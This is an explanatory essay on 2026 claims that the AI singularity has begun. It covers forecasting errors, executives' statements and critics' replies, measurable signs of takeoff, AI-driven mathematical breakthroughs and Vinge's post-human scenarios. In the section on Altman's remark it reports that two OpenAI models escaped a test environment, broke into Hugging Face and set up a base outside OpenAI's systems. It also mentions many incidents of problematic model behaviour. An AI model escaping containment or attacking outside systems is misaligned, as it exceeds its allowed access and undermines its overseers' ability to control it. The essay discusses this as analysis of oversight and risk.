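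The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, brought the project's dates sharply forward. Its authors all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development a great deal. Before the update, even the author who expected it soonest gave it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 range from 35 to 65 per cent.

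Their main evidence was an estimate, of the kind METR had published five days earlier, that AI is already speeding up research at one company. The new dates are therefore only as reliable as that estimate, and outsiders can't see much of the basis for it. Forecasters should change their forecasts when new evidence arrives, but the expected date moved by more than a year within a few months, before AI had taken over the research.

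### How much forecasters missed before any wall

Other forecasters made larger errors. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The largest errors came from the public and from superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent records of predicting world events. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress. The leaders of AI companies came closest, though they were slightly too optimistic.

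Todd included his own mistakes. He had been more bullish than most people, but had predicted that the best AI score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32 per cent by the end of 2026. By September it was 94 per cent.

The superforecasters' error about revenue was smaller than it looks. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the companies had reached $100 billion by July, so the forecast was close on the amount but poor on the timing.

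These errors suggest that forecasters will still misjudge speed when they reach the steep part of the curve, if there is one. The revenue forecast was off by at least five months. At the speed *AI 2027* gives for September 2027, five months would contain about twenty years of progress at the old pace. The errors are not evidence for Vinge's claim about what follows the singularity, since nobody claims that superhuman minds were running the world in 2025.

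## Altman's claim in July 2026 that the singularity has begun

On 25 July 2026 the podcast *Relentless* released an interview in which Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said "We are now, like, in the singularity." According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), he added that he and his colleagues had once discussed the singularity over lunch "in a very not-serious way". A few days before the interview's release, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Many people therefore took his remark as a comment on the break-in.

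Other technology leaders made similar declarations in 2025 and 2026, but they meant different things by them.

| Date | Speaker | Claim | Likely meaning | What would make it false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2025 | Altman | "the takeoff has started" | AI is speeding up AI research | Research goes no faster with AI than without it |
| May 2026 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | "in the foothills of the singularity" | The steep part is still ahead | Progress levels off |
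| 22 July 2026 | Elon Musk | "We are in the Singularity" | AI beats people at many things | Almost nothing |
| 25 July 2026 | Altman | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | AI can improve itself | AI research would stall without people |
| October 2026 | Jack Clark, Anthropic | The singularity began this year | Science is moving too fast for people to follow | Scientists keep up |
| 22 November 2026 | Musk | "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived" | AI beats the best people at nearly all intellectual work | People are still better at a good deal of it |

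None of these claims needs a vertical asymptote.

### How the claims hold up

Altman made the most modest claim of the six in *The Gentle Singularity*. By June 2025, scientists were telling him that AI made them two or three times as productive. He called the use of AI in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", which he distinguished from a system that rewrites its own code without help. He was probably right in this sense. METR's best guess in November 2026 was that AI accounted for most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace, although Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up.

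Small examples of the stronger kind already existed in 2025. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, described the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that repeatedly proposes and makes one change to its own code, then takes a test. After 80 generations, its score on a standard programming test had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. But it was rewriting only the software around a language model, not the model itself. Ord expects this kind of fast loop to run out of improvements quickly.

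Hassabis's claim is harder to test because he didn't say when the singularity would happen or how far machine intelligence would rise. Shivam reports in *AI singularity explained* that Hassabis described the current progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal.

Musk had been announcing the singularity since January. In August he gave the reason that AI is "already superhuman at many things", as quoted in Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. That is true, but it was arguably true of calculators and chess computers too. In November he made a bolder claim that is easier to check, announcing superintelligence in reply to a joke about a mathematical proof, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). Two days earlier, the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge had announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann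 hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. A solution to a problem this hard is evidence of superhuman ability in one field. In the same month, however, METR found that models were still worse than people at judging philosophical arguments and couldn't design useful new tests of AI. By the usual definition of superintelligence, Musk's claim was therefore false, at least for the models METR tested.

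The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied to Musk that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, whereas most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Driving isn't what people usually mean by intellectual work, so the cars' limits are weak evidence on their own. How quickly teenagers learn to drive is more relevant, because research also requires people to learn from little experience.

On the same day, Musk also wrote "Welcome to the singularity" about a claimed 25-fold safety improvement in Tesla's driving software, according to a news report copied to a web forum (srmanuel, 2026, *Welcome to the Singularity*). Such an improvement would make the cars much safer, but it is finite and has no obvious connection to machines designing better machines.

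Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the most useful definition. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reports that Clark told the International Monetary Fund the singularity had begun in 2026 and, quoting Vinge, defined it as the moment when AI speeds up science to a pace that people struggle to follow. This claim can be tested in each field separately, and could turn out to be false. In mathematics the evidence supports him, since people may need months or years to work through the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October. In May, Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, had written that people "might soon" build an AI able to develop its own successor. So the singularity, as he defines it, can start before recursive self-improvement is complete.

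The founders of the payments company Stripe told their investors in August that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January. Kahn reports that new sign-ups to Stripe had risen 50 per cent in a year, the biggest jump in its history, and that the number of companies formed through one of its services had more than doubled. These figures are good evidence that AI makes it easier to start a business. But better tools could cause a jump like this even if AI were improving at a constant rate.

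Some executives chose their words more carefully. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers "the AI exponential", which is closer to what METR has measured. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in late November that superintelligence "is arriving", and he expected models that automate AI research to come later. Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia said in March that AI had in effect already reached the human level, but he later dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up".

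### The replies

The news site Business Insider asked several researchers about Altman's remark. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that Altman believed it. He pointed out that Altman had recently not expected AI to be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research until March 2028. This is a fair criticism if "the singularity" means that AI has taken over the research. AI may reach that point before 2028, since by October OpenAI's agents succeeded at almost half of the two-to-four-hour tasks its researchers gave them. But those researchers still supplied most of the key ideas, so the agents were doing far less than half of the research.

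"Rapid progress is not itself the singularity," said Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. He had told Popular Science that the singularity also requires machines to take over science and engineering, after which progress becomes too fast for people to keep up. According to Axios, people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure in August.

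In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, Riemer and Peter (2026) objected that a language model can't change while it is running. Its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are fixed after training, so the system that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing it. Making a model smarter takes another training run, which people have to start. This is correct, but Good's argument requires only a machine that can design a better machine, and an engineer can design a better computer without changing her own brain. Riemer and Peter accept that models help improve parts of their own systems. METR's November estimate suggests this help matters more than their July article implied.

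They also reject the idea that people and machines can be placed on a single scale of intelligence, since AI is far better than people at some tasks and hopeless at others that any child can do. This is a good objection to drawing intelligence as one line on a graph, but a weaker one to an intelligence explosion, which depends mainly on the abilities that AI research uses.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because current systems can't keep learning as they work. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes him comparing them to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". A company can partly get around this by training a new model every few months on what the company has learned since the last one. The lack of continual learning may therefore slow self-improvement to the pace of training runs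 without stopping it.

Other critics focused on whether AI has goals of its own. Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto, said that AI systems "do not want anything". Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, that in a real singularity AI would set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. Such goals matter a great deal for safety, but the growth equations don't require them. If people ordered each new generation of machines to design the next, the feedback would be just as strong.

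Of the people Shivam quotes from Business Insider, only James Barrat, who has long written about the dangers of AI, agreed with Altman. He thought the Hugging Face break-in showed that AI had "slipped from our control". Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, replied that the break-in was a drill, that a person at OpenAI had started it with the usual safeguards off, and that a physical firewall would have prevented the attack.

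"Drill" seems too mild for this. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over several days, and the attacker set up a base outside OpenAI's systems, although OpenAI could still shut the models down. In October, Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* cited a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had done things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. One missing firewall can't explain them all. But a program can escape human control without being very intelligent. In 1988 the Morris worm, a short program written by a graduate student, spread much further than he intended and disabled thousands of computers.

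Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a prominent critic of the AI industry, also complained that none of the executives had defined the word, which was mostly fair in July. He mentioned companies that had cut staff because of AI and then quietly rehired people. Those cases are some evidence about ordinary jobs, but little evidence about the speed of research inside AI companies. He thought current systems could do at most two of ten tasks that an AI as good as the best humans should manage. He made that count before OpenAI's 722 papers and Alpöge's announcement, so it needs redoing for any task that requires original discovery.

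He doubted that later generations would call any single magic moment the singularity. Altman likewise wrote in his essay that the singularity "happens bit by bit", but told the podcast, "This is the moment."

### Whether people inside could notice

Bostrom suggested that nobody may be able to tell when the singularity begins. He compared it to falling into a black hole, where a traveller crosses the event horizon and "everything still seems the same as before", although she can never return.

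The comparison leaves out that the traveller could calculate when she would cross the horizon, by her own clock, if she had measured the black hole's mass from a safe distance. She would know when the moment had come, even though nothing special would happen then. Whether people could do the same for AI depends on what kind of threshold they are crossing.

Altman wrote that technological progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", but is one smooth curve. An exponential looks this way from every point, as the graphs of 2^t showed, so it has no special point that people could notice crossing. It is therefore odd that Altman announced in the same essay that humanity is "past the event horizon", since someone could have made the same observation about the curve a century ago.

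Exponential growth can still take AI past a threshold that the curve itself doesn't define, such as the ability to do most research jobs. Kelly, whose essay argued that the singularity always seems near, made a similar distinction in a recent exchange with readers. He thought a fundamental phase change could happen "any day now", long before any runaway growth in intelligence, and admitted that he had confused the two.

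A curve with an asymptote goes to infinity at a particular date, which an observer can estimate in advance. If a quantity follows the plain hyperbola and its last two doublings took eight months and four months, it will reach infinity four months from now. In practice the measurements would be rough and the curve would probably bend away before then. But people living through the rise could see the doubling times shrink, and they could not correctly say that the asymptote had arrived while they were still measuring finite values.

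The only observers who could miss the singularity are machines whose thinking speeds up with it. In the four-year argument, people see the doublings of computer speed get shorter and shorter. By the machines' own sense of time, however, every doubling takes two years and the process never ends, so the hyperbola feels like a steady exponential. The machines could discover the difference by watching something that doesn't speed up with them. When they think 64 times as fast as people, they get through 64 days' worth of thought between one sunrise and the next. People in 2026 still think at the old speed, so they don't have this problem.

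If people can always predict two years ahead, their prediction horizon moves forward with them and they never reach it. Similarly, a person walking through fog who can see 50 metres in every direction never reaches the wall of fog in front of her, but she can easily tell when the fog thickens and she can see only ten metres. A constant prediction horizon is nothing new, but people would notice if it shrank.

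In June 2025 Altman expected AI systems to produce novel insights in 2026, and by July 2026 one had helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old problem in algebra. If the singularity means that prediction has become impossible, this one correct forecast, made about a year ahead, is slight evidence against his claim that the singularity has begun.

Bostrom's comparison works best for a point of no return, which need not show up on any growth curve. Marcus says that people can still "perfectly well shut this stuff off", and each company probably can shut off its own systems, but getting all of them to stop is harder. In July more than 1,100 researchers at leading AI companies asked governments to prepare ways of slowing AI development in case they are needed. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". People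 could lose the ability to stop AI development without any sudden change in the technology, and might find out only when they tried.

### Signs that people could check

The time between generations of AI is one of the most useful things to watch, because growth in steps can't reach a vertical asymptote unless that time keeps shrinking. Release dates are a rough public substitute. According to figures Shivam cites for Anthropic's leading models, Claude Opus 4 came out 444 days after Claude 3 Opus, its successor came out 186 days later, and the next model came out 73 days after that. Each gap was about 40 per cent as long as the one before. If that pattern had continued after the last of these releases, in early February 2026, the next gaps would have been about 29, 12 and 5 days, and Anthropic would have released infinitely many models by the end of March.

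Instead the gaps averaged roughly 60 days in 2026, at least until July. So far this looks more like a minimum generation time than Solomonoff's shrinking series. But companies choose release dates and version numbers partly for marketing, and a released model may have done little to build the next one. A better record would list when each model finished training and how much of its development the previous model did. Only the companies have that information, so governments have a good reason to ask for it.

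A second sign is the share of AI research that humans still do. The most quoted figure is Anthropic's statement that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code the company adds to its products, but this is a poor measure because writing code is only part of research. In a more informative Anthropic experiment, Claude agents worked on an open-ended problem in AI safety and closed 97 per cent of the gap between a weak result and the best one available, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent in about a week. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and Anthropic said that its models were still much worse at choosing goals.

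A company could test this by letting AI run part of its research for a month without human decisions and seeing how soon progress stalled. It could also record how much of each development cycle is spent waiting for people. If human decisions take 10 days of a 60-day cycle, even infinitely fast AI could only shorten the cycle to 10 days, a sixfold speedup. For an intelligence explosion to go much further, people would have to give up most of those decisions, and somebody inside the company would notice.

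A third sign could be that forecasts about AI become unreliable at shorter ranges. To test this, forecasters would need to answer the same kinds of question about AI every few months, looking three months, one year and two years ahead, and somebody would need to score their answers. If AI progress became twice as fast and forecasters could still predict the same amount of progress, they could predict only half as far ahead in calendar time, so errors that used to appear in two-year forecasts would start to appear in one-year forecasts. Todd's scoring of 18 months of predictions found large errors, but it doesn't show whether the range is shrinking. Scoring the same people on subjects that AI affects less, such as election results, would help check that the forecasters themselves hadn't become worse.

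To test for the point of no return, governments could rehearse a pause with the leading companies and compare how long it takes with the time between generations of AI. If agreeing on and carrying out a pause took three months and a new generation arrived every two months, at least one more generation would arrive before the pause took effect.

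## Mathematics in 2026, after AI overtook most researchers

Mathematics is probably the first science in which machines have overtaken most researchers, at least at solving problems that somebody has already stated. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* recounts that the leading AI models struggled with arithmetic in 2023 and came close to the best school pupils in competitions in 2025. During 2026 they solved problems that professional mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

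| Date in 2026 | Result | AI system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 May | Counterexample to the unit distance conjecture of 1946 | Internal OpenAI model |
| 20 July | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions | Claude Fable |
| Early September | Proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down | Internal OpenAI model |
| 6 October | 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, three of them soon withdrawn | Internal OpenAI model |
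| 20 November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis of 1859 | Internal Claude model, with Levent Alpöge |
| 23 November | Proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture of 1979 | Internal Claude model, then OpenAI's |

The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős conjectured that the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points, but OpenAI's model found arrangements that exceed this limit. A week later, human researchers adapted the proof's central technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026).

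### Quick to check and very hard to find

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that turn one point into another using only addition and multiplication of its coordinates. A map is reversible near every point if points close together always land in different places. The conjecture said that a map of this kind must then be reversible everywhere, so that even distant points never land in the same place. Other kinds of map can easily be reversible near every point but not everywhere. If you wind a thread repeatedly round the same groove of a reel, neighbouring points on the thread touch different parts of the reel, but points a full turn apart touch the same part.

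The counterexample is a map defined by three short formulas, which Terence Tao sets out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog, What's new. The map's Jacobian determinant, a measure of how much it stretches small volumes, is −2 at every point, so the map is reversible near every point. But it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). A patient student could check both facts by hand. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) describes a computer check dated 20 July, the day Alpöge announced the map.

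Finding the map was much harder. A general map of this kind has 120 adjustable coefficients in each of its three formulas, and 1,329 coefficients of the determinant must all be zero. Tao thought it highly unlikely that anyone would find such a map by brute force.

By the next day mathematicians had largely explained why the map works. A product of three different linear factors can be written as one linear factor times one quadratic factor in three ways, because any of the three can stand alone. Multiplying the two parts therefore sends three different pairs to the same product. If the product changes slightly, its roots move slightly, and it stays clear which root belongs to the linear part, so the multiplication is reversible near each pair. The difficult step is to restrict the multiplication to a set of pairs equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao could confirm by calculation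 that one choice works, but he had no fully satisfying geometric reason for it.

### A proof that people certified before they understood it

The Riemann hypothesis limits how much the number of primes below a given value can differ from a standard estimate. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million. In its original form, the hypothesis is that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even numbers and at complex numbers whose real part is one-half.

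In August an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The model failed, but it showed that at least 67.2 per cent of the zeros the hypothesis concerns lie where Riemann said, up from the previous record of 41.6 per cent. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged the hypothesis no closer to a solution than before. OpenAI's October release included a proof of a weaker version. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* that he had never expected to see such a proof in his lifetime. Alpöge began his main effort with Claude on 6 October and had the crucial idea on 15 November.

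He released the proof in Lean, a language in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed logical rules, so a program can check it mechanically. The proof has 17,374,215 lines, and HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that one independent checker accepted it in under 28 minutes and another in just over three. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 600 days to get through it.

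A checker confirms only that the conclusion follows. People also had to check that the theorem in the files was the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof did not assume it. The volunteers who maintain Lean's main library of mathematics did this within a day. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they ran the checkers on an inert copy of the proof, in case the original files contained malicious code.

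Hardly anyone had expected the proof so soon. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the forecasting site Metaculus had put it in the 2040s as late as July and in 2035 just before the announcement. Tao had said "maybe 2050" 35 days earlier. The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, superforecasters had given a 10 per cent chance that even one more of the seven would fall by the end of the year. (Matt Schwartz had bet on a proof by then, at even odds, in December 2024. He won $200.)

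People were off by about a decade in predicting when the result would arrive, but they verified it in one day. Even if Vinge was right that nobody can foresee what smarter minds will invent, people may still be able to judge some of the inventions afterwards.

Understanding a proof takes longer than verifying it, and Alpöge admits he does not yet follow all the arguments in this one. He had steered Claude towards a combination of two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and near the end Claude "far outpaced" him. He called the code "full of garbage", according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, and expects other people to simplify the argument a great deal. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, was very excited by the proof but found it "slightly unsatisfying".

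The VP ≠ VNP proofs of 23 November went further, because Anthropic published its proof before any human mathematician had checked it. The conjecture concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For the two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 13-by-13 table, both have more than six billion terms. A shortcut gives the determinant in fewer than a thousand multiplications, but nobody had found one for the permanent. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains that Claude proved no comparable shortcut exists, because the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

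### The work that is left

Formal checking used to be slow human labour. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), a workshop leader recalls software engineers volunteering a few hours at weekends for a project on the prime number theorem. In September Claude wrote a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, mostly on its own. People now do less of the translation into code, and their main job in checking is to decide whether a formal statement means what its author says it means.

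A larger job is to understand what the machines have proved. Thomas Dietterich chairs an advisory board of the main server for mathematics preprints. In The Indian Express' *‘Like a conversation with a fellow mathematician over coffee’*, he suggested treating OpenAI's October papers like "a notebook full of results from a deceased mathematician". Michael Rubinstein, at the University of Waterloo, has already drafted an explanation of the methods in the Riemann proof.

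Machines may take over some of this work too. Tom Verhoeff, a retired Dutch mathematician, spent a year working with AI models on a 1965 conjecture about reordering objects by swapping neighbours, and ended with a proof of about 150 pages. In September he asked Claude Opus 5.5 for a new proof without showing it the old one. Within hours it had the two main ideas for a proof that is now under 30 pages long, according to IO+'s *How a mathematician watched AI grow from servant to grandmaster* (2026). He had tried the same thing in March and got nothing useful. So a machine's proof can be easier to read than the one it replaces, although a single case can't show how often that happens.

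People still choose most of the questions. Akhil Mathew prompted the question that led to the Jacobian counterexample. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London finished weeks of routine work in a day with GPT-5.5 Pro, and compares himself to a conductor who no longer has to be the whole orchestra. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers enjoyed the experience less. Twice he worked on a problem for a long time and then watched a model solve it at the first attempt.

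Credit causes the most open conflict. After OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, two mathematicians working on the same problem asked whether the company had used their unpublished research, which OpenAI denied. Brian Conrad, a number theorist, criticised Alpöge for releasing a proof he did not fully understand, according to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026). Conrad's former student Alessandro Masullo had worked on his own attempt without AI for nearly 12 years, and released his unfinished draft on the same day as Alpöge's proof.

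The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, reserves authorship for people. Anthropic nevertheless named an internal Claude model as the author of its VP ≠ VNP paper, according to NDTV.

### The medallists' declaration

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems. In the text reproduced in Digi24's *Cei mai mari 25 de matematicieni ai lumii avertizează asupra amenințării AI*, they argue that solving problems is only a tool and a proxy for the real goal, understanding. In the past, solving a famous problem almost always meant finding a new idea, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying until students could learn it. If companies use the number of solved problems as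 a score, they can raise it without anyone learning much. The medallists also worry about students, who become researchers by struggling with problems that AI could now solve for them.

More than 7,000 people had signed within a week. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that standards of understanding have always changed. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret what AI produces, as they already do with the longest human proofs.

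Events since May support both sides. People drew new ideas from the unit distance and Jacobian results within days, as Nguyen would expect. But those results were short enough to study, and the medallists are concerned about speed. Nobody can study 372 groups of results that closely in the weeks before the next release.

### The early-career survey

Three mathematics students at MIT surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from nearly 60 institutions about how their plans had changed since mid-July. About 70 per cent said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics, and 9 per cent more likely, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey*. Aaj Tak's *क्या भविष्य में खत्म हो जाएगी गणितज्ञों की नौकरी?* reports that about 76 per cent of respondents felt less motivated to work on hard problems, and that nearly as many feared research funding would move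 from universities to AI companies.

Worried people may have been more likely to fill in the survey's online form, and respondents who reported a lower chance of staying will not necessarily leave. But the survey closed just after OpenAI's October release and well before the Riemann proof, so it may understate the gloom now. VietNamNet's *76% nhà toán học trẻ tính đường bỏ nghề* reports that one student found it hard to concentrate in seminars because their own work seemed unlikely to matter. Established mathematicians whom Understanding AI interviewed in July were often more cheerful, perhaps because they already had permanent jobs.

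### What mathematics can and can't show about a singularity

AI can produce a sudden run of famous results even if its ability rises steadily, because a problem counts as solved only when the whole proof is finished. If the difficulty of 1,000 open problems is spread evenly from 90 to 110 on some scale, an AI that starts at zero and improves by 10 points a year will solve none of them for nine years, then all of them in the next two. The results of 2026 are therefore compatible with linear, exponential or even faster growth in ability.

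Mathematics in 2026 shows that a field's output can jump while its institutions carry on at their old speed. Universities still teach and hold seminars, and the Clay Institute still considers a prize only after a proof has been published, at least two more years have passed, and mathematicians have generally accepted it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis took six weeks to find, but nobody had published a readable version by late November, so the prize can't come before late 2028. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, has said that its rules date from a "pre-AI era".

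Other fields cannot be expected to cope as well. No program can check an economic policy or a medical treatment in half an hour, and people may discover an error only after it has done harm, whereas a wrong proof harms almost nobody. People also chose the goals in mathematics and could ignore the answers, so the case is weak evidence about life with machines that make the decisions, or about what people would do with themselves if machines did every kind of work.

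None of these proofs produced a better AI system, either. Yudkowsky argues that they are still a warning, because the methods behind them should work for anything that people can test, including AI research. Understanding AI considers it equally possible that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. METR's findings on work that needs judgement favour the second view for now, but Yudkowsky's concern still applies to the large part of AI research that can be tested.

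One result could directly benefit AI. On 24 November OpenAI published the exact exponent for multiplying large tables of numbers, which takes up most of the computing in AI models. Doubling the width of the tables multiplies the work by eight with the school method, and by about 4.8 with the new exponent of 2.25. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) cautions that any practical gain depends on how well the method runs on real chips. OpenAI also proved that no method of this type can have a lower exponent, so future machines cannot find one, however intelligent they become.

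Many problems remain unsolved, including the Jacobian conjecture in two dimensions, more general versions of the Riemann hypothesis, and four of the seven Millennium problems. One of the four is P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Xataka's *La IA ha encontrado nuevas pistas para uno de los grandes problemas* gives the example of a huge sudoku, which can take days to fill in and minutes to check. After the November proofs, the chance of an answer before 2028 rose on betting markets from 5 per cent to more than 50. Neither figure is very reliable, because forecasters had just misjudged the Riemann hypothesis by about nine years.

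## Accounts of being alive after the singularity

Vernor Vinge subtitled his 1993 essay "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era". He thought that if the singularity was possible, nobody could prevent it, because a country that banned the research would only give its rivals the lead. Even the best outcome he could imagine for people troubled him.

### Extinction, servitude or promotion

The human race could die out. Good had hoped the machine would be docile enough to explain how to control it, but Vinge replied that it would no more be humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

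He thought extinction might not be the worst outcome, because superhuman minds would still have uses for human-level ones, either inside devices or as small components of larger minds. Some of these human-level minds might only process signals. Others might seem very human, except for a devotion to one task that would put a person today in a mental hospital. They might be the closest thing to humans left, though none would need to be flesh and blood.

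Machines might instead keep people in comfort. Vinge imagined a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities, which could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9 per cent of its time free. He called this a wonderful dream but doubted it would last. Rules strict enough to make the slave safe would also make it less capable than a machine without them, and competition would favour the more dangerous machines.

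In the outcome Vernor Vinge liked best, people become their own successors by raising their own intelligence, which he called intelligence amplification. He suggested starting with better computer networks, links between brains and computers, and chess tournaments for teams of people and machines. The chess results have since become discouraging. Such teams could beat the best programs in the 2000s, but a human partner now adds little or nothing to a top program.

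Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be safer than building AI, but decided he couldn't promise it. People evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a machine built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human. The first enhanced people could also form "a rather sinister elite". He felt able to ask only that they treat everyone else well, perhaps even letting the unenhanced feel like masters.

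### The trouble with living for ever

Vinge thought that if the singularity went well and nobody had to die, immortal people would face a dilemma. A mind that never grew would, after a few thousand years, look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. Growing would prevent this, but the mind might eventually feel little connection with the person it used to be.

A mind of fixed size has to forget old things to make room for new ones, and may keep having the same thoughts without knowing it. It wouldn't literally become a tape loop. Even a memory of 1,000 bits has about 10^301 possible states, so no brain would return to exactly the same state in any length of time that matters. The repetition is less bleak if the world keeps changing, because new people and events would give even a forgetful mind something new to think about.

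Growth is harder to dismiss. If a mind grew by only 1 per cent a year, it would be about 21,000 times its original size after a thousand years. No single year would feel like a death, but the original person would make up a very small part of the result. Adults have mostly forgotten being four, yet few think that the four-year-old died. Vinge argued that the gap between the original and the later being would keep widening, though he also said that the later being would be everything the original was, and vastly more.

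He expected the idea of a single self to weaken too. If minds could copy themselves, merge, and exchange thoughts much faster than speech allows, it would be unclear where one person ended and the next began. He suggested that the boundary might depend on the speed of the connection. On this view, the two halves of a human brain feel like one person because they exchange signals through about 200 million nerve fibres, while two friends feel separate because they have only words and gestures.

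Even without ageing, other causes of death would limit how many people lived long enough to have these problems. International Business Times UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* reports a 2026 calculation by Bostrom. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have roughly a 0.07 per cent chance of dying each year. If that risk never rose with age, they could expect to live about another 1,400 years. Half of them would still die within the first 990 years, from accidents, infections and so on, and about one in eight would reach 3,000. Bostrom called his figure a conservative lower bound because a superintelligence could also reduce those risks. The calculation assumes a world without ageing and provides no evidence that anyone can stop ageing.

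### Four kinds of survival

"Surviving" the singularity can mean at least four things: staying alive, remaining the same person, understanding what happens, and having a say in it. People can already have some of these without the others. A patient under anaesthetic is alive and still herself, but doesn't understand what the surgeon is doing and can't object. Vinge's pampered, unenhanced humans would be alive and unchanged, but would only appear to have a say.

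Four well-known accounts of the future differ on what would happen to people. Ray Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines. Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) imagines a world where no work needs doing. Sam Altman expects much of ordinary life to continue. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody would survive.

| Account | Staying alive | Remaining the same person | Understanding events | Having a say |
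| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kurzweil | Yes, without ageing | He thinks so | Yes, with a much larger mind | Assumed |
| *Deep Utopia* | Assumed | Uncertain, since people can redesign themselves | Perhaps, with enhancement | Over their own lives, at least |
| Altman | Yes, if AI is safe | Yes, for most people | Enough to adapt | Yes, if access to AI is wide |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | No | No | No | Only before anyone builds it |

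### Kurzweil's merger

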